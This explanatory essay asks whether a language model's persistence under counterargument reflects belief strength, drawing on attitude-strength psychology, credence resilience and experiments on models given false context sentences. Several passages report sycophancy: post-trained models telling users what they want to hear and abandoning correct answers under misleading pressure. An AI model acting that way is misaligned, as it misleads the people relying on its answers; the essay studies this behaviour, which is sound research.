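# Does a language model's resistance to counterargument show how strongly it believes something?

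## What belief strength means and how it is tested in people

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word, and writes by making such predictions one after another. When people dispute its answers to factual or moral questions, it sometimes changes them and sometimes doesn't. In psychology, resistance means keeping an answer when someone challenges it, and it is one sign of a strong attitude. Whether a model's resistance also measures how strongly it believes an answer depends on what belief strength is and on what else could make the model keep that answer.

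Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and the model answers Canberra. The user objects that Sydney is larger, that the user grew up there, and, falsely, that the constitution names Sydney as the seat of government. The model replies that Parliament has sat in Canberra since 1927, and it keeps its answer when the user presses twice more. In real exchanges, models often give in. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models with three turns of argument on multiple-choice exam questions. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept a correct answer under sustained misleading argument in only 27.32% of cases.

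Any of four things could lead a model to answer "Canberra" all three times despite counterarguments. It may have a belief-like state about Canberra being the capital of Australia, meaning an internal state that makes it assert the claim, reason from it and act on it across many contexts. (The term leaves open whether the model literally believes anything.) "Canberra" and "capital of Australia" also appeared together many times in its training text. Its first answer is still in its context when it writes the second. And its developer may have trained it to stand by its answers.

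### Base models, post-trained models and probes

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), describes the two phases of training. In the first, the developer gives the model the opening of a passage, has it predict the next word, and slightly adjusts its internal numbers so that it would give the actual next word a higher probability. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues text, but nobody has taught it to converse or to please people.

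The second phase of training produces the post-trained model. In the most common version, the model writes several replies to the same prompt, people rate them, and further training makes highly rated replies more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein write that such methods make models "get better at telling users what they want to hear". This is one source of sycophancy, which means agreeing with a view because the user holds it, regardless of the evidence. Sycophancy lowers a model's resistance to counterargument, but other training can raise it. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), fine-tuning against persuasion raised the robustness of one small model, Mistral-7B, from 35.7% to 79.3%.

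A probe is a small classifier, separate from the language model, that uses the model's internal activations instead of its words. Activations are long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes a sentence. The probe takes some of these numbers, but not the sentence itself, and predicts a property of the sentence, such as whether it is true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person accepts a claim.

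### What makes an attitude strong

Social psychologists took up attitude strength after Allan Wicker's 1969 review found that attitudes predicted behaviour poorly. This contradicted Gordon Allport's 1935 claim that attitudes determine what each person will see, hear, think and do. Miller and Peterson (2004), in *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength*, recount how researchers in psychology and political science then went from asking whether attitudes predict behaviour to asking which ones do. The general answer was that only strong attitudes do.

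That answer would be circular without an account of strength. The standard one comes from Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty, who in 1995 defined the strength of an attitude as the degree to which it shows "durability and impactfulness". Miller and Peterson divide this into four criteria. A strong attitude persists over time, resists change under attack, affects how a person processes information, and guides behaviour. For language models, we can call the first criterion stability, meaning that the model gives the same answer across time, wording and setting when nobody argues against it. We can call the last two together impact, meaning that a stance affects what the model infers and does, beyond stating it.

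Strength in this sense is separate from extremity. Two people may oppose capital punishment equally on a nine-point scale, yet one of them may change sides after reading a leaflet. Attitudes also differ from beliefs, because an attitude is an evaluation for or against something, while a belief concerns a matter of fact, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. The criteria for strength apply reasonably well to beliefs too, since each concerns what a mental state does rather than what it is about, but most of the human evidence is about attitudes.

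The criteria are also not independent of one another. An attitude measured in March can hardly guide a vote in November if it has disappeared by June. *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability* (2022) treats stability as one of the main reasons strong attitudes predict behaviour.

### Answers without attitudes

The best-known evidence on stability comes from *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964), which found that people's answers to policy questions often changed. It drew on interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions up to three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the ten expected by chance. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reports rank correlations between consecutive rounds of about 0.3 to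 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their place in the ranking, and 0 would mean that the first answer didn't help predict the second. Party loyalty was far more stable than views on any policy.

If people were gradually changing their minds, their answers in the second round of interviews should have predicted their answers in the third better than their first-round answers did. Converse found that the first round predicted the third just as well. Setting aside the implausible possibility that people deliberately switched sides at each interview, he concluded that only one simple model fitted the data. In this "black and white" model, a hard core of people have a fixed opinion and everybody else answers at random. The model fitted almost perfectly on the most abstract question, which was about government versus private enterprise in housing and electrical power. It fitted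 less well on the others, which he attributed to a small group of people who had really changed their minds.

In Converse's model, giving the same answer twice can be weak evidence that someone has an opinion. Let *s* be the share of people with a fixed opinion. They all repeat their earlier answer, and half of the rest, who answer at random, repeat theirs by luck, so the share who match is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. If 65% of people match, *s* is 0.30, and more than half of those who match have no opinion. A third round helps, because only a quarter of the random answerers match all three times, but they still make up over a third of the people who do. Converse could estimate how many people answered at random but could not identify them.

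Some critics blamed the survey questions rather than the public. Smith's review of them includes John Pierce and Douglas Rose, Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson. They argued that people had stable attitudes but that imprecise questions made their answers vary. Converse had anticipated a similar objection. He found that respondents who had raised a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers on that topic, almost as stable as party loyalty, even though the wording was the same. This is hard to explain if the questions alone were at fault. Smith thinks both camps draw too sharp a line between having an attitude and having none, and that there is a continuum between the two, which seems right. But he also collects evidence that many answers don't reflect a real attitude. In a 1978 survey, 4.7% of respondents declined to place themselves on a scale from liberal to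 conservative when the interviewer did not mention "don't know" as an option, and 22.4% declined when the interviewer did. In another study, between 62% and 83% of the people who did not know a basic fact about an issue still had an opinion on it.

A language model is easier to question repeatedly than Converse's voters were, but its stability over time is less informative. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that each new conversation starts with the model in the same state and with no memory of earlier prompts, so an experimenter can ask a question a thousand times without the model recalling its last reply. But a deployed model's internal numbers are fixed, so giving the same answer in June as in March shows only that nobody retrained it. A more useful test of stability is whether the model gives the same answer when the wording changes, when the question arrives inside a different task,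 or when the options swap places. Chance can still produce repeated answers, since a model that chose between two answers at random would keep its first answer through two challenges a quarter of the time.

### Whether strength is one thing

If the marks of belief strength always occurred together, it would hardly matter whether a researcher measured resistance or another mark. Psychologists have studied extensively whether they do, using factor analysis, a family of methods for finding out whether a single unmeasured quantity can explain the correlations among several measured ones.

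Krosnick et al. (1993), in *Attitude Strength*, ran three studies on ten or so attributes that distinguish durable and consequential attitudes from others, including extremity, certainty, importance, knowledge, direct experience, and accessibility (how quickly an attitude comes to mind). They measured attributes by more than one method, so that they would not mistake correlations produced by similar question formats for evidence of a common cause. Some attributes were strongly correlated, but most were not, and fitting the data required a model with several factors. Krosnick et al. concluded that it makes most sense to treat all of the attributes as distinct.

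Whether importance and knowledge appear to reflect one thing depends on the kind of factor analysis. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008), in *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, show this with one data set on capital punishment and abortion. An exploratory analysis, which lets clusters emerge from the correlations, puts importance and knowledge on one factor. A confirmatory analysis, which tests a specific hypothesis, rejects the single-factor model. The usual index of misfit, which should be 0.06 or lower, was 0.37 and 0.39 for that model on the two topics, and 0.03 and 0.06 when importance and knowledge were separate.

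Eaton and colleagues suggest that a better way to settle it is to compare what each attribute predicts. People who were certain of their policy views and people who thought those views important were both more likely than others to say that they intended to vote, but only importance predicted who actually voted. Certainty predicted whether people found any candidate other than their own acceptable, and importance did not. They conclude that "attitude strength" is an umbrella term for several outcomes with different causes. The voting result should concern anyone who measures a model's convictions by what it writes, because certainty predicted what people said they would do but not whether they did it.

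Miller and Peterson separate self-reports, which rely on a person's own assessment ("how important is this issue to you?"), from operative measures, which are based on the judgment process itself, such as how long the person takes to answer. In one comprehensive comparison, two measures of supposedly the same attribute, one of each kind, were virtually uncorrelated and predicted different things. A model's statement that it is 95% confident is a self-report, and its probability of giving the same answer again is an operative measure. The evidence from people doesn't justify substituting one for the other.

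### Resistance in people

In people, too, resistance has more than one cause. Albarracín and Karan (2022), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, sort the causes into three motives. A person may want to be accurate and find the argument poor, may want to protect a consistent self-image, or may have social reasons, such as fear of losing standing in a group or irritation at a pushy message. Only the first motive has much to do with the merits of the claim. Dogmatic people appear to resist more than others, though they are more willing to listen when the persuader is an authority they admire. We can learn something about these people from both tendencies, but rather little about any particular belief they hold.

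Greater confidence can even accompany less resistance to counterargument. Albarracín and Karan describe an experiment on defensive confidence, the trust people have in their ability to defend their attitudes. People with more of it were less inclined to stick to articles that agreed with them on abortion and euthanasia. They read opposing articles and changed their minds more.

Resisting a message can also change how certain people are of their attitude. In 2002 Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty told participants to argue against a message that attacked their own view. In one experiment they described the message as weak or compelling, and in a second they varied its actual strength. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) recounts that participants' attitudes afterwards were much the same in both conditions, but those who had resisted a compelling message were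 more certain of theirs. They apparently took their success as a reason to be more certain.

The 2023 work tested a variation of the same idea on 241 students who favoured drug testing for welfare recipients. It showed them all the same three arguments against testing, after telling half to expect the weakest arguments on that side and half the strongest. The students wrote down their thoughts, and a computer then gave them fake feedback. Some were told that their thoughts had refuted the message very well (nine out of ten), and others that their thoughts had strongly supported their own opinion. Among students who believed they had refuted the message, certainty averaged 7.0 on a nine-point scale when the arguments were labelled strong and 6.12 when they were labelled weak. Among those who believed they had only supported their own side, the averages were 6.53 and 6.66 respectively, no real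 difference. The labels had no significant effect on the attitudes themselves.

Testing people's resistance by arguing with them may change how strongly they hold an attitude, since a failed attack can leave a person surer than before. People can also become more certain of an attitude without becoming more favourable, so a researcher who records only which side they are on will miss the change. In a model, any such effect could last only as long as the conversation, because the next one starts afresh.

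Researchers usually find that people resist persuasion better when they are more certain of their attitudes, but this depends on the attitude. In the experiments in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008), greater certainty made one-sided attitudes more resistant and mixed ones less resistant, as though certainty strengthened whatever tendency the attitude already had. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asking a language model to state its confidence made it easier to persuade, the reverse of what the researchers expected from studies of people.

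### Credence and resilience

Philosophers call the probability that someone assigns to a claim at a given moment a credence. A credence's resilience is how little it changes when other information comes in. Brian Skyrms introduced resilience into the philosophy of probability, and James Joyce later tied it to the amount of evidence behind a credence. More evidence for and against a claim may not raise or lower a credence, but it will usually make the credence harder to change.

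Two coins illustrate the difference. A gambler is certain that the first coin is fair but knows nothing about the second, whose bias towards heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely (a uniform prior). The gambler gives a probability of 0.5 that the next toss lands heads for both coins, for the first because it is fair and for the second because the prior is symmetric.

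Now each coin lands heads ten times in a row. The credence about the fair coin stays at 0.5, because the gambler already knew it was fair and past tosses don't affect the next one. The credence about the other coin rises to 11/12, or about 0.92. If the bias is *p*, the chance of ten heads is *p*¹⁰, so large values of *p* have become much more plausible than small ones. The probability of an eleventh head is the average of *p* with these new weights, which is the integral of *p*¹¹ from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of *p*¹⁰ over the same range, or (1/12)/(1/11). After *n* heads and no tails, the credence is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so a single head is enough to raise it to two thirds.

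Before the tosses, asking the gambler how likely heads was could not have distinguished the two states of mind. The same problem arises with high credences. The gambler's credence in heads for the second coin is now 11/12, the same as it would be for a third coin known to have a bias of exactly 11/12. If each of these coins then lands tails ten times in a row, the credence for the second falls back to 0.5, while the credence for the third stays at 11/12. Two answers to which a language model assigns equal probability may likewise differ in how easily they change.

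Resilience is always relative to some body of information. No run of tosses would change the gambler's credence about the fair coin, but it would change at once if the gambler learned that someone had switched the coin for one with two heads. Likewise, a measurement of a model's resistance applies only to the kind of challenge used to measure it.

Whether a challenge contains any information also matters. If a user only writes "are you sure?", a reasonable believer has little reason to change their credence, however weak the grounds for it. An experiment with empty challenges can therefore show that a model is pliable, but standing firm under them is not much evidence of resilience. To test resilience, the challenge has to be one that would have changed a less well supported credence.

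### Frequency artifacts

A model's stored answer is the one it gives from training alone, with no document or argument in the prompt. How readily it gives that answer has a lot to do with how often the relevant words occurred together in the training text. Resistance to counterargument may therefore be just a frequency artifact, meaning persistence that can be explained by how often words or pairings occurred in training, without the claim having any wider role in the model's reasoning or action.

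The second half of the definition matters more than the first, as the Canberra example shows. If the model's persistence is a frequency artifact, it will keep completing "the capital of Australia is" in the same way under all sorts of pressure, but little else will follow from it. When asked to plan a day trip from Sydney for someone who wants to watch the federal Parliament in session, the model may suggest a walk to a building in Sydney. If the model has a belief-like state, the itinerary will include the drive to Canberra. Choosing the test question takes care, because "Canberra" and "Parliament House" often appear together, and a model could get many apparent inferences right by frequency alone. A fair test needs consequences that few people have written down.

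An answer that is firm because of repetition can still express a belief. Repetition strengthens belief in people too. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect: a statement seems more valid to people who have met it before, presumably because it feels familiar. In *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments*, Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques presented persuasive arguments to participants once or twice, and in all three studies repetition made the arguments more persuasive. The participants still believed what they had come to accept, though for a poor reason.

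Repetition is not always a poor reason to believe something. If many people who have looked into a matter independently report the same thing, the number of reports is evidence. A base model that gives more weight to claims repeated in its training text is to that extent relying on testimony. But ten thousand copies of one report carry no more evidence than the original, even though they also raise the count, so frequency can mislead a model much as it misleads people. This can make a model's belief-like state less reliable, but it doesn't show that the state is absent. Whether the model has such a state at all depends on the role the state plays.

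### Conditions for attributing belief to a model

Some critics think that the question of whether a language model has beliefs does not arise, since it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to reach it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and they track the truth about many things as a by-product. A program that predicts text well might also do so by keeping track of what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein say explicitly that if it doesn't, talk of its beliefs would be of little use.

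They also explain why the usual ways of measuring human credence fail for language models. An economist can offer a person a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows and see which bet the person prefers. The economist can promise a model a dollar, but the model cannot receive it, and it is unclear that it would care. They propose using probes and similar tools to look for an internal representation of truth, and they set four conditions, each a matter of degree, that it should meet to count as belief-like.

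The first is accuracy. On questions where the model ought to know the answer, the representation should mostly mark true claims as true, since otherwise it could not help explain the model's success. But accuracy alone proves little. An early probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did very well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", its accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the network layer and the training method. The probe had picked up something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

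The second condition is coherence. A model that marks a claim as true should mark its denial as false, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. It should also handle combinations of claims roughly as logic and probability theory require. Coherence is not sufficient either, because properties other than truth are just as coherent. For example, the property of being believed by most Westerners might pass the same tests.

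They use "uniformity" to mean that a model should represent truth in the same way, readable by the same probe, whether the subject is cities, numbers or people. Their reason is partly practical. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but then nobody could find out what it believes about a new one. The evidence so far is slightly against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false statements can differ even between plain statements about cities and negated ones.

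The last condition, use, is the most important for the present question. The model must use the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, to decide what to write. An experimenter can test this by altering the activations so that the model represents a true sentence as false, then checking whether the output changes to match. In one of their examples, a model chooses between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for someone going out in the rain. If it recommends the umbrella, but switches to the newspaper when the experimenter pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, it was using that representation.

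Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions include nothing that corresponds to resistance, one of the psychologists' criteria. Use corresponds to impact, and coherence covers much of stability across wordings. They consider how a model's beliefs should behave over a conversation and allow that perhaps some should survive new information, but they leave the matter open. On their account, a representation could therefore satisfy every condition and still change at the first objection. A model might also defend an answer against every objection while failing coherence and use completely.

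### How one rate of persistence fits several strengths

Arithmetic with log-odds shows that persistence alone is far from enough to determine how strong a belief is. The log-odds of an answer are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of the alternative. Zero means an even chance, +1 means about 73%, and +3 about 95%. This scale suits language models because they give every candidate word a score before choosing one, and the difference between two candidates' scores is the log-odds between them. It also suits evidence, because under Bayes' rule new evidence adds to the log-odds or subtracts from them.

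In an invented example, the influences on a model's answer after a challenge add together. One model starts at +3 for Canberra and loses 2 because it tends to agree with users. A second starts at +1 and loses nothing because it lacks that tendency. Both end at +1 and keep the answer about 73% of the time. Real influences may not add so neatly, but other combinations can produce the same result just as easily.

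| Model | Log-odds before the challenge | What the challenge changes | Log-odds after | Gives the original answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 (95%) | −2, agreeableness towards the user | +1 | 73% |
| B | +1 (73%) | nothing | +1 | 73% |
| C | +3 (95%) | −2, the argument taken as evidence | +1 | 73% |
| D | 0 (50%) | +1, pull of its own earlier answer | +1 | 73% |

If belief strength means credence, models A and C believe equally strongly that Canberra is the capital, B is well behind them, and D ranks last. B ranks first if we go by movement, although that may be only because the argument was bad and B had no tendency to please the user. A's credence may be perfectly resilient, since its answer shifted because of the user's presence, not because of any information about Australia. D has no view on the matter and is defending the result of a coin toss.

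Other measurements can distinguish these cases. Asking the question many times in fresh conversations, with no challenge, separates A and C from B, and B from D, but not A from C. To separate A from C, the experimenter has to present the same argument without a user who endorses it, for instance in a document that the model reads. If the labels in the table are right, A should then stay near 95% while C falls to 73% as before. To find out whether any of the four uses the claim in its reasoning, the experimenter has to drop the argument about capitals and ask for the itinerary.

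## Facts contradicted by a single sentence: the effect of training frequency

The smallest counterargument is one false sentence placed before the question. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a prompt that states "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks for the capital. A model can reply with its stored answer, Warsaw, or with the one in the prompt, London. The false sentence comes with no source or reasons, so the test measures resistance only in a very limited sense. But researchers can repeat it tens of thousands of times and compare the results with how often each name appeared in the training data.

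Yu and colleagues paired 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals, which gave 62,992 prompts. For each prompt, they let the model write a sentence and checked which city the sentence contained. They mostly studied the Pythia models, a family of base models trained on a public dataset, the Pile, so they could search its 210 million documents for every country and city and sort the prompts into ten groups, from the rarest names to the most frequent.

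The model kept the stored answer more often for countries that appeared more frequently in its training data. Larger models kept it more often overall. This increase appeared first for the most frequent countries and extended to rarer ones only as the models grew.

The models also copied the false city less often when its name was common, even though common names should be easier to produce. They tended to give the stored answer when the false sentence named Beijing, and to copy when it named Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Perhaps Beijing is so closely tied to China that calling it the capital of Poland conflicts with two stored facts instead of one. If the model represents each capital as belonging to only one country, that would be a modest inference. It could equally be two word associations having the same effect.

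Yu and colleagues also traced the stored answer to particular attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model is choosing the next one. In Pythia-1.4B, one head was responsible for much of the promotion of the stored capital. When they multiplied its contribution by −0.7, stored answers fell from 43% to 4% of cases, copied ones rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the effect of frequency disappeared. The head favoured geographical words in general, and the same adjustment did not increase copying on a set of facts from other fields. Whatever made frequent capitals persist in this model was therefore at least partly specific to geography, and falls short of the uniform representation of truth that Herrmann and Levinstein ask for.

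### Susceptibility

Counting kept answers misses smaller movements. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined a susceptibility score that uses the model's whole probability distribution over answers. For a fixed question, with *C* the text placed before it and *A* the answer, the score is

χ = H(*A*) − H(*A* | *C*),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, here in units called nats. To get H(*A*), one averages the model's probabilities over all the texts and takes the entropy of the average. To get H(*A* | *C*), one takes the entropy after each text separately and then averages.

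Suppose half the texts support "yes" and half support "no". A pliable model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after a text supporting it and 0.1 after a text opposing it, while a steady model gives it 0.5 after every text. For both models the average probability is 0.5, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.69 nats. The pliable model has only 0.33 nats of uncertainty left after any given text, so its score is 0.37, while the steady model still has all 0.69, so its score is zero. Susceptibility is therefore close to the opposite of resilience, and like resilience it applies only to the texts the experimenter chose.

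Du and colleagues wrote questions on 122 topics about real and invented people and places. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), answers about real names were significantly less susceptible on 73 topics with open questions and on 61 with yes-or-no questions. But a model cannot have a stored answer about an invented person, so this mostly compares having an answer with lacking one. Their comparison among degrees of familiarity is more relevant. The rank correlation between susceptibility and how often a name and its answer occurred within fifty words of each other was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variance in ranks. Very frequent pairs rarely had high susceptibility scores, but rare pairs had both high and low ones.

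### The capitals experiment on 31 models

In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models. They kept Pythia and GPT-2 and added base and post-trained versions of two newer families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral-3. They counted a model as showing the frequency effect if its rate of stored answers had a rank correlation of at least 0.3 with a country's frequency and was at least five points higher for the most frequent tenth of countries than for the rarest. Seventeen models met both conditions. Going by the results for each model, these were 13 of the 19 base models and 4 of the 12 post-trained ones.

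The effect can be very large where it appears. Pythia-12B kept the stored capital for 10.9% of prompts about the rarest countries and 74.5% of prompts about the most frequent. Fouilhé and colleagues highlight the effect's absence in the post-trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. But the 14B model gave the stored answer only 0.3% to 2.4% of the time at every level of frequency, which is too low for an effect to show. Its base version is better evidence that the effect can be absent, because it kept between 21% and 32% of stored answers with no upward trend.

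Part of the difficulty is measuring frequency. Yu and colleagues could count names in Pythia's training text, but the developers of Qwen3 and Ministral-3 have not published theirs. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore used wordfreq, a software package that scores how common a word is in a mixture of web pages, Wikipedia and news. The same scores apply to all 31 models, but they reflect how often the country's name appears, not how often its capital is stated, and "Jordan", "Chad" and "Turkey" also occur in plenty of sentences unrelated to geography. The mixture may also differ from a given developer's training text.

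They suggest that this mismatch could explain the missing effect in Qwen3. They also suggest that Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) against Pythia's 300 billion, has stored facts about even rarely mentioned countries so well that frequency no longer matters. That is possible, but the 14B models readily gave up those answers in this test, which seems to count against it.

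A model can also seem to resist weakly because it never knew the fact. When shown no false sentence, models with 1.4 billion parameters or more gave the right capital at least 85% of the time, so they had a stored answer for most countries. The remaining failures were probably mainly on countries rarely mentioned in the training data, which would make the effect of frequency look larger than it is. The problem is worse for book authors. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of them, so their failure to resist a false author is not evidence of how strongly they believe anything.

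Post-training had no consistent effect on how often models gave the stored answer. Averaged over six kinds of fact, including capitals, book authors and official languages, the rate fell by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 in the reasoning version of Ministral-3, but rose by 20.9 in Ministral-3's instruction-following version. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text to continue, without the conversational format that post-trained models normally receive, and classified only the first ten tokens. The figures may therefore not apply to ordinary chat, especially for reasoning models, which usually write at length before they answer.

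The wording of the question had a larger effect than any of this. Changing it alone moved the rate of stored answers by up to 95 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 80). After the same false sentence, Qwen3-14B never gave the stored capital in the question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Text that begins with "of course" tends to continue with something everyone knows, and a model trained to predict text can learn this pattern. If the rate of stored answers measured belief strength, this change in wording would have taken the model from no belief to near certainty.

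Fouilhé and colleagues also negated the false sentence, so that it truthfully said the capital of Poland is *not* London. The smallest Pythia model they tested preferred London to Warsaw in 96% of cases after the false sentence and in 97% after the true one. A mention of London was enough to produce this preference, so it would be wrong to say that the false sentence had persuaded the model. Pythia-12B preferred London in 51% of cases after the false sentence but only 9% after the true one, so the larger model did respond to the sentence's meaning. Yet writing the false sentence twice, which adds no evidence, brought the rate to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model.

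### Page views and a prior answer

The experiments on capitals do not show what happens in commercial chat models with less familiar facts. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models on 450 questions from PopQA, a collection of questions about films, books, people and other subjects. Jeripity Venkata measured popularity by each subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, which ranged from 27 to 492,490. Page views reflect what people look up, so they are a less direct proxy for training frequency than a word count, though they do refer to the right subject.

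Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier results conflict because researchers mixed up three situations, or regimes. In single-source updating, the model sees only the false sentence and the question. In competitive integration, it has first given its own answer. In task-appropriate selection, the instructions tell it whether to rely on the document or on its own knowledge. The table gives the share of questions on which each model adopted the false answer. The first two columns of figures cover the least viewed and most viewed thirds of subjects, and the last gives the overall rate on a separate sample of 100 questions.

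| Model | False sentence alone, least → most viewed | After its own answer, least → most viewed | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 98.7% | 95.3% → 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% → 98.7% | 94.6% → 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% → 97.3% | 96.0% → 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% → 94.0% | 64.4% → 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% → 72.0% | 84.6% → 53.8% | 50.6% |

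Over all 450 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time when the sentence stood alone and 85.1% when it came after the model's own answer. For most of the models, the subject's popularity made a clear difference only in the second case, but Llama 4 Maverick resisted more on popular subjects even in the first. The drop cannot be attributed to the model's earlier answer alone, because the message that followed it also opened with "New source disagrees".

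Jeripity Venkata estimated the effect of popularity with a logistic regression, which treats the log-odds of following the false sentence as a straight-line function of the logarithm of page views. Llama's coefficient was −0.445. With natural logarithms, a hundredfold rise in page views changes the log-odds by −0.445 × ln 100 = −2.05. This multiplies the odds of following the false sentence by e^(−2.05), or about 0.13 (0.07 to 0.23 using the coefficient's 95% confidence interval). If Llama follows the false sentence 85% of the time for a film with 300 views a month, the odds are 5.7 to 1. For a film with 30,000 views, they should be about 0.73 to 1, or 42% of the time.

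If the model had started at 99%, the same shift would have lowered it only to 93%. An effect of popularity is therefore hard to see when rates are near 100%. GPT-5.5's two rates for the false sentence alone, 99.3% and 98.7%, differ by one answer out of 150. Popularity may have had some effect there that this test was not sensitive enough to detect.

The last column of the table makes it hard to treat following as a sign of weak belief. GPT-5.5 adopted nearly every false answer when the sentence stood alone, but only 6.1% when it was told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. It still had its stored answers, but had apparently treated the question as being about the document. That is a sensible reading of a prompt that supplies a statement and then asks about it, and a person who read "The capital of Poland is London" at the top of a comprehension test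 might well write "London" too.

The answers that the false sentences contradicted were also not all correct. Without any false sentence, the models answered between 39.6% and 62.0% of the questions correctly. In a version of the test that merely told the model what it had said before, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The regression did not control for whether the original answer was right, so Llama may have resisted more on popular subjects partly because it more often had the right answer.

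The false answers pose a further problem because Jeripity Venkata drew them at random from the same category as the true ones, and some were absurd. One sentence made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Another named John Farrow, a film-maker who had been dead for decades, as director of *Breaking Bad*, a series first broadcast in 2008. A model can reject these without any firm view about the right answer, and can do so more easily when the subject is famous and it has dates to compare. Jeripity Venkata found 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the false sentence alone. Llama had initially answered most of them correctly, and a minority had implausible false answers. With all 60 removed, the association between popularity and resistance fell by more than half (from 0.338 to 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1) but remained significant.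 Implausible answers confound the effect of training frequency, but rejecting them may still be evidence of belief, since rejecting Farrow because of the dates would mean using one fact to judge another.

Other evidence suggests that popularity is not the best predictor of persuasion. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes experiments with DynamicQA, a set of questions about fixed, changing and disputed facts. A fact's rate of change predicted persuasion more consistently than its popularity did. Surprisingly, models gave up fixed facts more readily than changing ones. If resistance showed strength of belief, these models would believe most firmly in the facts most likely to be out of date. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to each subject's entry in the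 database Wikidata. But PopQA's facts are mostly fixed, and edits to them tend to reflect editors' activity rather than changes in the world.

### Exposure without reliability

In ordinary text, a fact that appears often also tends to appear consistently, so it is hard to tell whether frequency or consistency makes a model hold on to it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, separated the two effects by writing the training text themselves. They trained small models from scratch on nine million text games in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. They varied how many games each rule appeared in, from 900 to 90,000, and independently varied how often the rule was changed so that the usual tool never worked and another one did.

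Even in a normal game the key fails one time in five, so a single failure proves little. If the rule changes in a share *ν* of games, the probability that it has changed after *k* failures is

π(*k*) = *ν* / (*ν* + (1 − *ν*) × 0.2^*k*).

For *ν* = 0.05, the probability that the rule has changed rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. Each failure multiplies the odds of a changed rule by five. The formula does not include the number of games the player has seen, provided that the player knows *ν*.

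Models with plenty of exposure came close to these values. They put 22% of their probability on the other tool after one failure and 56% after two, and they switched sooner for rules that changed more often. When a rule had appeared in only 900 games, each failure shifted the probability less. More exposure made the models more responsive to evidence, apparently because they had learned better what a failure meant.

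Earlier work had suggested the opposite. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), models trained on data where some categories were much more common than others stored the common ones in their weights and, when the imbalance was extreme, stopped learning from examples in the prompt. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues had taken this to suggest that rules seen often in training should resist evidence more.

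Their own brief test of a larger model, OLMo-3-7B, fits the older expectation better. Across nine rules, the more strongly the final post-trained version favoured the usual tool beforehand, the less it switched after one failure, with a rank correlation of −0.97. It switched 95% of the time for weak rules and 74% for strong ones. They caution that part of this difference comes from the starting point, because the model was already less likely to choose another tool for strong rules before anything had failed. High credence can therefore be mistaken for resilience, since a model that heavily favoured the usual tool can still favour it after a failure, even if the failure reduced that preference as much as it should have.

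The small models show that frequent exposure to a fact need not make a model resist contradiction, and that whether it does may depend on what the model learned about reliability from its training text. These results don't establish what happens with natural text, because the models had a vocabulary of 108 words and their training text contained no false assertions, only tools that failed.

### Word association or reasonable confidence

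When a model resists contradiction more on facts that were frequent in its training data, the reason could be word association rather than belief. "Poland" and "Warsaw" appeared together so often that one makes the other more likely, and a single mention of London is too weak to override that. The geographical attention head fits this explanation, as do the large shifts in results from changing the wording or repeating the false sentence once.

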